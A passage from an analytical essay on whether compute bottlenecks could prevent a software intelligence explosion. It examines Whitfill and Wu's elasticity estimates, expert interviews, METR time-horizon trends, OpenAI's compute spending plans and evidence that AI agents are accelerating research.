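Some ways of improving AI hardly require large experiments. Developers can write better prompts, fine-tune existing models on small amounts of data, or build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide up tasks. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual techniques of this kind often improved performance in a particular domain by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as about a hundredfold increase would.

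Davidson uses these routes to dispute the premise that progress needs compute-heavy experiments. In the production function with a negative ρ, the scarcest input limits output. But he thinks AI research may have several routes to much more capable AI, in which case a shortage of compute would block progress only if it affected every route.

Sceptics argue that gains from any one kind of improvement are likely to run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Some improvements have a low natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed can become only twice as fast. Other improvements affect only part of the compute that a model needs. If two necessary processes each account for half of that compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress depends on the other. They therefore expect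 AI to produce growth spurts, probably beginning with work that is easy to check, such as making inference faster.

An explosion on the scale Davidson describes would need about seven separate fivefold gains that multiply together. Past techniques achieved gains of that size only in particular domains, and some of them overlap. Testing scaffolding also takes compute, because developers have to run agents on long tasks to see whether a change helped. These routes could plausibly keep progress fast for months after large experiments became the limit, but there is little evidence that they could replace large experiments altogether.

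### Davidson's estimate

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Nearly all of the increase would have to come from software efficiency, since a developer can enlarge its training runs only a little by taking chips from other work.

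The research speedup needed depends on the current rate of software progress, which is uncertain. If software efficiency now triples every year, a 100,000-fold gain would normally take about ten and a half years, so research would have to run at least 10.5 times as fast to achieve it in one year. A ceiling of 5.7 on the speedup would rule that out, since software would improve only about 500-fold in the year even if ideas got no harder to find. But estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues go as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, the same gain would need only a fivefold speedup, which the ceiling would narrowly allow if ideas got no harder to find.

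Davidson expects compute to become a serious limit only late in an explosion, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown enormously. The first table partly supports this. With a hundred times today's labour, the pace is 6 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times if ρ is 0. With a thousand times today's labour, the pace at the two values already differs by a factor of three.

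His estimate of 10 to 40 per cent is close to Erdil and Barnett's view that an explosion is unlikely but possible, and he says he is unsure whether he disagrees with them about the outcome. In July 2026, two METR researchers who helped write Cunningham's paper also left the question open. They did not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments, overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

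Part of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of an explosion. If ρ is −0.1, σ is 0.91, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* implies that progress can't explode unless φ exceeds 1. But if α is 0.5, progress could still speed up to about 1,000 times today's pace. If ideas got harder to find only slowly, that could be enough for a 100,000-fold improvement within a year, which Davidson would count as an explosion.

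## What has been measured about research's dependence on hardware

Sceptics of a software explosion assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, a figure that comes from factory data. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity between compute and labour from the choices of AI developers. One of their estimates implies that compute and labour easily replace each other, and another implies that they can't replace each other at all.

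### Inferring substitution from budgets

Since σ is the response of the input mix to relative prices, Whitfill and Wu could infer it from how much more compute per employee developers used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They assume that developers get their research done at the lowest possible cost, which gives:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute.

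The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. The results tables count 27 firm-years (one developer in one year), although the stated periods add up to 25. Staff numbers include people who do no research. Wages come from company accounts, job postings and salary websites, and compute prices come from GPU rental rates. Training compute is Epoch AI's estimate for the models each developer released. Research compute was not public, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one-third of training compute for every developer in every year.

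They fitted two models. The raw-compute model uses the equation above. The frontier-experiments model replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute (T). This adds a term:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + constant

The table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets:

| Data or method | Raw-compute model | Frontier-experiments model |
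|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Both main estimates reflect developers' shift in spending from staff towards compute. In the raw-compute model, developers were replacing labour with compute, which had become much cheaper relative to wages. In the frontier-experiments model, they were spending a growing share of their money on near-frontier experiments. These became more expensive relative to wages because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, which suggests developers couldn't do without the experiments.

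The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rose, which few sceptics claim. Whitfill and Wu also calculate larger standard errors (0.66 and 0.42) to allow for errors in the data. With these, the 95 per cent interval for the frontier-experiments model reaches 0.72, just enough to include the factory figure. Even these standard errors may be too small, because grouping the data by developer gives unreliable standard errors when there are only four developers.

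The raw-compute result is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They write that every check gave qualitatively similar results, but an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.89 is below 1, which makes compute and labour complements. The practical difference may be small, because with a weight on compute of 0.5, a σ of 0.89 still allows research to run about 325 times as fast as today.

### A result without data on research compute

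The one-third assumption matters most in the frontier-experiments model. If K is always T ÷ 3, then ln(K ÷ H) equals ln(T) − ln(H) − ln(3). Putting this into the model's equation and rearranging gives:

ln(H) = σ × ln(T) − σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

Research compute no longer appears in the equation, so the estimate of −0.10 describes only how headcount varied with relative prices among years with similar training compute. If a developer's headcount followed the size of its training runs, training compute would explain all the variation in headcount, and the estimate of σ would be zero whatever its true value.

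Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute also hides the most direct evidence of substitution. If labour became 10 per cent more expensive relative to compute, and a developer responded by running 10 per cent more experiments with the same staff and the same size of final run, the true σ would be about 1. The constructed data would show no change in research compute, so the estimated σ would be zero. The estimate would instead be too high if developers had cut experiments relative to final runs as compute got cheaper.

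Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that their frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot, because they in effect assume that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant.

The rearranged equation contains σ twice, so the estimate can be checked. The paper estimates σ from the price term and does not report the coefficient on training compute, which should imply the same value. Growth rates give a rough idea of what that coefficient might imply. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year across the field. If wages were flat and compute per dollar improved by 30 per cent a year, the equation gives a σ between 0.5 and 1.0. This calculation is crude and keeps the one-third assumption, but its result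 is far from −0.10 and closer to the factory figure.

The raw-compute model has a different weakness. Its outcome is effectively a third of training compute per employee, so it measures how quickly final training runs grew while chips got cheaper. Developers also enlarged those runs because investors gave them more money and larger models worked better. The regression attributes all of that growth to falling chip prices, so its estimate of 2.58 is probably too high.

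Whitfill and Wu offer a test as a reason to doubt the raw-compute model, but the test can't show which model is better. They argue that if the raw-compute model were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, yet the estimate changes enormously. But the outcome was itself calculated from training compute, so adding training compute as an explanatory variable would change the estimate even if the raw-compute model were right, unless that model fitted the data perfectly.

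### What counts as training

Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one-third and Epoch AI's ratio of about nine describe the same 2024 OpenAI budget but define training differently. Whitfill and Wu use a broad category that OpenAI listed as "compute to train models", although Epoch AI finds the division between this category and research compute unclear. Epoch AI counts only the final runs of released models as training. Cunningham and colleagues call all the rest experimental compute, although some of it was used for other work.

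Whitfill and Wu combine the two definitions by applying the ratio from OpenAI's broad category to the compute of released models, which is close to Epoch AI's narrow category. Their estimate of research compute is therefore far too low. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the video model Sora Turbo together took about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A third of that would cost about $22 million on H100s at $2 an hour and 30 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed. OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute that year.

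This error would not affect σ if it were the same size every year, because replacing one-third with nine changes only the constant in the equation. Differences between developers don't affect σ either, since the regressions allow each developer its own constant. But a change in the ratio over time at the same developer can affect σ, and the ratio can change quickly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and by the estimates given earlier OpenAI's research and development compute roughly tripled in 2025. That happened after the period covered by the paper's data, but there is little reason to think the ratio was steady over the previous decade, when training runs grew by several orders of magnitude.

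### What five researchers expected

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would raise research labour 900-fold. The copies would run on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

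| Researcher | Normal time for the progress, and time with the copies | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x to 3x |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 2.5x to 10x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3x to 10x |

Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting for compute. All five still expected some speedup, which counts against a σ of zero.

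The answers do little to narrow the range further. In the production function, with a weight on compute of 0.5 and no loss from duplicated work, a 900-fold increase in labour gives a twofold speedup if ρ is about −1 and a twentyfold speedup if ρ is about −0.07. Nearly all the published estimates of ρ from other industries fall between these two values.

The researchers disagreed most about how much could be gained by managing experiments better. Researcher 3 thought running tests at smaller scales wherever possible would make experimental work ten times as fast, while Researcher 1 expected a 5 per cent gain. Estimates of the gain from allocating staff and chips better ranged from 5 per cent to a hundredfold. One interviewee warned that small tests can miss methods that work only on large models. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers may not improve GPT-2 even though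 it works on GPT-3.

Compute also grows in the scenario, which would help the copies run more experiments, so the same researchers might have given lower figures if the supply of chips had been frozen. However, their estimates cover all AI progress, including the part from larger training runs. If that part makes up half of normal progress and continues at its usual pace, a threefold overall speedup requires software to improve five times as fast.

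The interviews took place in March 2024, before developers had agents that could do much research. Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

### The past decade as a test

Compute for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the current boom in neural networks, while research labour has grown by three or four. These are rough guesses, but compute per unit of labour has clearly risen far more, perhaps 30,000-fold, than the equivalent ratio did in the factory studies.

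If compute and labour were strong complements, a shift of that size would mean that adding more of one of them had almost no effect, either in 2012 or today. Suppose ρ is −0.4 and the two mattered equally in 2012. Then 1 per cent more labour today would speed up research by 0.98 per cent, and 1 per cent more compute by only 0.02 per cent, so developers would have little reason to spend billions of dollars a year on research compute. If the two matter equally today instead, the figures are reversed for 2012, and hiring more researchers then would have achieved almost nothing. With a ρ of −0.1, the split is 0.74 to 0.26, which is more believable. The history therefore fits a ρ near zero better, or a different formula.

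The argument is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Their number has not grown by orders of magnitude and may have fallen. Effective labour has grown perhaps tenfold in a decade, after allowing for duplicated work and less selective hiring. If experiments and labour mattered equally ten years ago and ρ is −0.4, 1 per cent more experiments would now speed up research by 0.72 per cent, and 1 per cent more labour would speed it up by 0.28 per cent. This is consistent with developers competing fiercely for both chips and researchers.

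A thought experiment also counts against this version. Suppose a developer had OpenAI's hardware but staff who thought ten times more slowly. It would presumably progress much more slowly. If bringing its staff up to normal human speed would help that much, it would be a coincidence if the benefit of faster thinking ran out at that speed. A sceptic can answer that researchers already ask for more compute, whereas the slow staff would have more than they could use. The benefit of extra labour could then be shrinking at about the present level without any coincidence, but the sceptic has to accept that extra chips would hardly help the slow developer.

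### Whether better algorithms need larger models

Small experiments will undervalue new methods if those methods bring most of their benefit on very large models. The main evidence, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, is a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. It found that pre-training methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. Over five years, the same research would give someone training small models about an eightfold gain and someone training the largest models about a 98-fold gain.

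Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show why this matters when hardware is fixed:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Improving A to 400 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 quadruples capability. In this case, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms that remained useless until the developer had more chips.

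The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the pattern could have arisen because developers expected to have more compute every year and so looked mainly for methods that suited large runs. If their hardware supply stopped growing, they might look for methods that work at the scale they have. We can't tell from the historical figures whether the pattern is inherent to AI methods or results from what developers chose to study. Either way, the figures weaken the usual calculation of effective compute, which ignores scale.

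### How strong the feedback loop is

Another approach is to ask whether AI's contribution to research is now large enough for progress to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold, a 15 per cent productivity gain per point on Epoch AI's capability index, by multiplying three quantities, whose product must exceed 1:

return to research × productivity gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress

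The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute has raised the index by about 6.5 points, and the calculation assumes that better algorithms have the same effect. The productivity gain must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current gain at 9 per cent per index point, compounded. They base this on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, but they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 per cent per point.

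Hardware lowers the figure further, because more productive staff still have to wait for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research costs and σ is 1, making staff four times as productive speeds up research only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The highest estimate of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below their own estimate of the current gain. The two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in METR's note on it. The paper is more useful as a list of what to measure.

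One of those missing measurements is how easily labour replaces experiment compute. In a newer paper, Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study a wider loop in which economic output pays for further research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation advances fast enough. They assume the strength of those bottlenecks instead of measuring it. Their simulation also lets research inputs grow with the economy, so it doesn't describe a developer with fixed hardware.

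Recent changes inside AI companies could provide better evidence of whether labour can replace experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Experiment compute can't have grown nearly as fast. If software progress sped up substantially over the same period, the agents' labour must have replaced experiments to some degree. If it barely changed, either experiments were the limit or the agents' work was worth little. OpenAI could tell these cases apart much better than outsiders could, because it knows how much compute its experiments used and which improvements came from them.

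### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to comparable research teams and compare the improvements they find. Random assignment avoids the main problem with company data, that developers with more compute also differ in many other ways. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned such trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed them as something developers could do, and cited no completed trial. They noted that trials with human researchers would be expensive and suggested using AI agents instead.

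They also propose a cheaper option: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would show which input matters more at present but would provide little information about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up research 1.41-fold if ρ is 0 and 1.38-fold if it is −0.4, a difference too small for any manager to judge. With a hundredfold increase in labour, which AI agents make affordable, the speedups are 10-fold and 3.9-fold, a difference that a trial might detect.

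A developer could also keep labour constant and reduce compute. If a team with a hundredth of the usual compute still made 10 per cent of the usual progress, that would point to a ρ of about 0, while 4 per cent would point to −0.4. The trial would need many teams, because luck plays a large part in research and a single good idea could outweigh the difference between 4 and 10 per cent.

Trials with small budgets would not show whether the discoveries work at the frontier. Researchers could test that separately by applying improvements found in small runs to runs ten, a hundred and a thousand times as large, and measuring how much of the benefit remains. If most of it remained, near-frontier experiments would matter less, and the raw-compute model would be the better guide.

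The largest of those tests would cost about $1.9 billion, because 20 teams would each run ten experiments, and an experiment with 1 per cent of Grok 4's training compute costs about $9 million at the rates used above. Only a few companies could afford that, and they would have to give up other research. Publishing past figures would cost far less. If developers disclosed how much compute they had used each year for experiments, final runs and internal agents, researchers could repeat Whitfill and Wu's regressions with real data instead of the one-third assumption.

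## Forecasts that tie progress to hardware growth

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known trend lines in AI forecasting. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the task length, in skilled-human time, at which each model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this 50 per cent time horizon doubled about every seven months. Anyone who extends the line assumes that whatever drove it, including hardware growth, will continue at the same rate.

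*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) explicitly ties AI progress to compute growth. Its model converts a compute forecast into a time-horizon forecast, so it can estimate how much later AI would reach a given time horizon if developers added hardware more slowly.

### From compute to time horizons

The model starts from effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

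Y is the 50 per cent time horizon, A is software efficiency and C is training compute. F can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve according to a second equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

This is the equation Whitfill and Wu used for the quality of algorithms, with 1 − β in place of φ and experiment compute, E, as the only research input. β is positive, so ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

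g_A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments raise this rate, and past discoveries lower it. If algorithms improve too fast for the supply of experiments, A^β outgrows E^λ and the rate falls. If they improve too slowly, the rate rises. It settles where β × g_A equals λ × g_E, so in the long run:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

With a λ of 0.8 and experiment compute growing fourfold a year, any gap from this long-run rate halves in seven or eight months. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this lag, so their forecasts show progress slowing slightly too soon.

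Let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Effective compute grows at g_C + g_A. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research and development compute, both grow at the same rate, g, and the horizon grows at:

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizons and OpenAI's research and development compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

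Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the whole multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon then grows 3.4-fold and doubles every 6.8 months, close to the historical trend. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to twofold a year, the horizon would double only every 13.6 months.

The historical data alone can't confirm the proportionality. Any other input that grew at a constant rate would fit the data equally well. Compute growth also never slowed enough to show how time horizons respond, so the prediction about a slowdown comes from the equations.

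### The premise about labour

The model rules out a software intelligence explosion because experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so a million automated researchers would add nothing to that progress. Since β is positive, past discoveries can't make progress accelerate by themselves either, and if compute stopped growing, time-horizon growth would fall towards zero. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the premise is contestable and say the model applies only while compute is the main bottleneck, or until a software explosion begins.

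An appendix adds human researchers to the equation, with a weight of 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on experiment compute. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute, so halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when labour is left out.

AI agents could change such forecasts considerably. Suppose total research labour, including agents, grew tenfold a year (an invented figure) while compute grew fourfold. With the appendix's values, the horizon would double every 5.6 months, and halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by only 28 per cent.

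### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line for models built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same across families built with different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes.

The dataset has 30 points, and most of the time horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. Only the Llama models were tested on METR's own tasks, and less carefully than METR usually does it. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R-squared).

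The points levelled off for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size fell as the models got larger. That ratio probably stayed closer to constant in the models behind METR's trend. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training error, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

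The fit is good across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it covers only two model families, and some levelling off remains. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. The fit also tests only the first equation, because the methods within each family stayed the same while training compute varied. The results therefore can't show whether better methods come from experiment compute, from researchers or from both.

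The slope also gives an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, because any growth in time horizons that training compute does not explain must come from better software. The central estimate is 3.5-fold a year, in line with earlier estimates. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the data give little information about how much of past progress came from software.

### The forecast

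Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's future compute from the company's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would match the 2029 to 2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

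Models would complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the old trend implies. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Higher thresholds have longer delays because models reach them later, after more time at the slower pace. The table shows this with invented numbers. The horizon doubles every seven months for three years, then compute growth halves and each doubling takes 14 months:

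| Doublings still needed | If the trend continues | With the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 months | 35 months | none |
| 8 | 56 months | 76 months | 20 months |
| 11 | 77 months | 118 months | 41 months |

Each doubling after the slowdown adds seven months to the delay. A model's 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. If it is an eighth as long, a task length eight doublings away at 50 per cent reliability is 11 doublings away at 80 per cent, and the delay is about twice as long.

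The delays also depend on whether γ stays constant. When Whitfill and colleagues let it fall as compute grows, to match the levelling off in their data, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability rose from two years to seven. The levelling off is slight, and 30 data points can barely establish it, yet it affects the delay more than most of the model's other inputs do.

### OpenAI's plans since then

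A 2025 headline in The Information put OpenAI's "computing cost problem" at $350 billion. In February 2026, the company told investors it was targeting about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported an increase in July. A company presentation from the same month put the total at about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan warns that the $856 billion covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the rise since February may reflect a change of definition.

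In the proportional model, a larger spending total matters mainly if it keeps compute growing fast for longer. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At a constant growth rate, spending would have to rise 1.45-fold a year to total $600 billion by 2030 (the February plan) or 1.65-fold to total $856 billion (the July plan). With compute per dollar improving by 30 per cent a year, OpenAI's compute would grow 1.9-fold a year under the February plan and 2.1-fold under the July plan, both far below the fourfold growth of 2024 and 2025. The time horizon would double about every 15 months under the February plan and every 12 under the July plan.

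OpenAI's spending will probably grow less evenly. Steady growth to $856 billion would take spending to about $366 billion in 2030, more than the $350 billion of revenue the presentation forecasts for that year. OpenAI may therefore plan to spend more in the early years and increase spending more slowly later, which would bring forward short time horizons but still delay long ones.

An analyst at the research firm Bernstein reached a lower figure from OpenAI's disclosed agreements, estimating that they would cost $614 billion through 2030 and peak at $184 billion in 2031, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The total could rise if OpenAI signs more agreements, or fall if some are delayed or cancelled. The plans also rely on rapid sales growth. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 but still expects to burn $40 billion in cash that year, as CNA's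 *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported in December.

### Why time horizons sped up

Time horizons have not grown in proportion to hardware since 2024. METR (2026) finds a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but only 131 days since 2023. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. Meanwhile, growth in newly sold chip capacity slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year.

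Doubling every four months means eightfold growth a year. With a multiplier of 0.89, compute would have to grow more than tenfold a year to produce that growth. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2025, and its research and development compute grew about threefold.

The acceleration came partly from leading developers taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic, which made the model with the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026, increased its compute from roughly 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. In the forecasting model, that 5.7-fold growth is enough for the horizon to double every 5.4 months, which would account for a little over a third of the acceleration. This estimate is rough because the two compute figures come from different methods and include chips that served customers. Anthropic also took the lead with only about two-thirds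 of OpenAI's compute, so its methods must have mattered as well as its hardware.

Developers also moved compute into reinforcement learning. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1 to 10 per cent of its training compute can do ten times as much of it with the same chips. The model doesn't distinguish between kinds of training, so it would count the resulting gains as better algorithms. The shift can't continue for long, because another tenfold increase would take all the training compute. If this shift is the main reason time horizons have grown faster, they should return to a slower trend once reinforcement learning takes a large share of training compute.

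OpenAI measures how well its models predict unseen text, which reflects pre-training. The results support this account for the years up to 2025. They changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of the company's progress over that period came from later training and from models that reason before answering. But the measure has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation for 2026. The data are also limited, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump in capability.

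The proportionality may also no longer hold because AI agents now supply research labour. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

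Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. METR also warned that the pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

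METR's finding about training compute is also consistent with experiment compute having driven some of the acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that counting the growth in Anthropic's research and development compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This result is closer to the proportional model, in which more experiments speed up software progress. But Tadepalli's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55, so it too contradicts the premise that experiment compute is the only research input.

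OpenAI's researchers say they would give up some of their compute to keep their coding agents, which they would not do if only experiment compute mattered. When OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. In a separate question, it was 40 per cent of the team's headcount. With Tadepalli's weights (0.45 for compute), those losses would slow research by 15 and 24 per cent, so the answers imply that the agents speed up research by roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times, well below the doubling METR found at Anthropic.

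Growing shares and reinforcement learning can plausibly explain much of the acceleration up to 2025. Explaining 2026 also seems to require additional research labour from AI, although most of the evidence comes from one company. The version of the model that includes labour is therefore a better guide than assuming progress is strictly proportional to hardware growth, as long as it counts AI agents as well as staff. Slower hardware growth would still delay progress in that version.

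### What METR can still measure

Some of the acceleration could come from how METR measures progress. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to estimate how long a person would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the task suite as nearly saturated. METR also has limited capacity and may skip some models, according to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

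The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a large systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move a forecast date by about five months at the recent pace. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that the analysis could not test.

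The same proportional increase in human time also adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have inflated growth in time horizons while leading models were in that range, but not the growth from about five hours (Claude Opus 4.5) to 12.

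*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new suite includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Time horizons on software tasks may therefore overstate how close models are to doing research on their own.

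Data from real work support the same conclusion about the level of ability. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50 per cent horizon was at most about three hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80 per cent horizon also grew far more slowly inside OpenAI between June and October than METR's trend suggests.

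At lower success rates, the growth looks much closer to METR's. In March the agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, and their success rate fell by about 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If that pattern holds for longer tasks, they would have completed about 24 per cent of eight-to-sixteen-hour tasks, so the task length they could handle at roughly the March success rate would have doubled twice in seven months.

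At the faster pace of one doubling every four months, models would complete one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability around the middle of 2027, before the hardware slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues projected for about 2028. A one-month task is about 167 working hours, 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's central estimate from early 2026. Even starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, models would reach that length late in 2027. A slowdown in 2028 would therefore mainly delay longer tasks and higher success rates.

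## Forecasts that combine hardware with automated researchers

A forecast that counts AI agents as research labour requires estimates of how many agents a developer will have and how good they will be. Both depend on how far AI has already progressed, so several models calculate progress and automation together. In these models, better AI automates more research, which produces better AI. The models differ in where hardware slows this loop.

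### Automating research task by task

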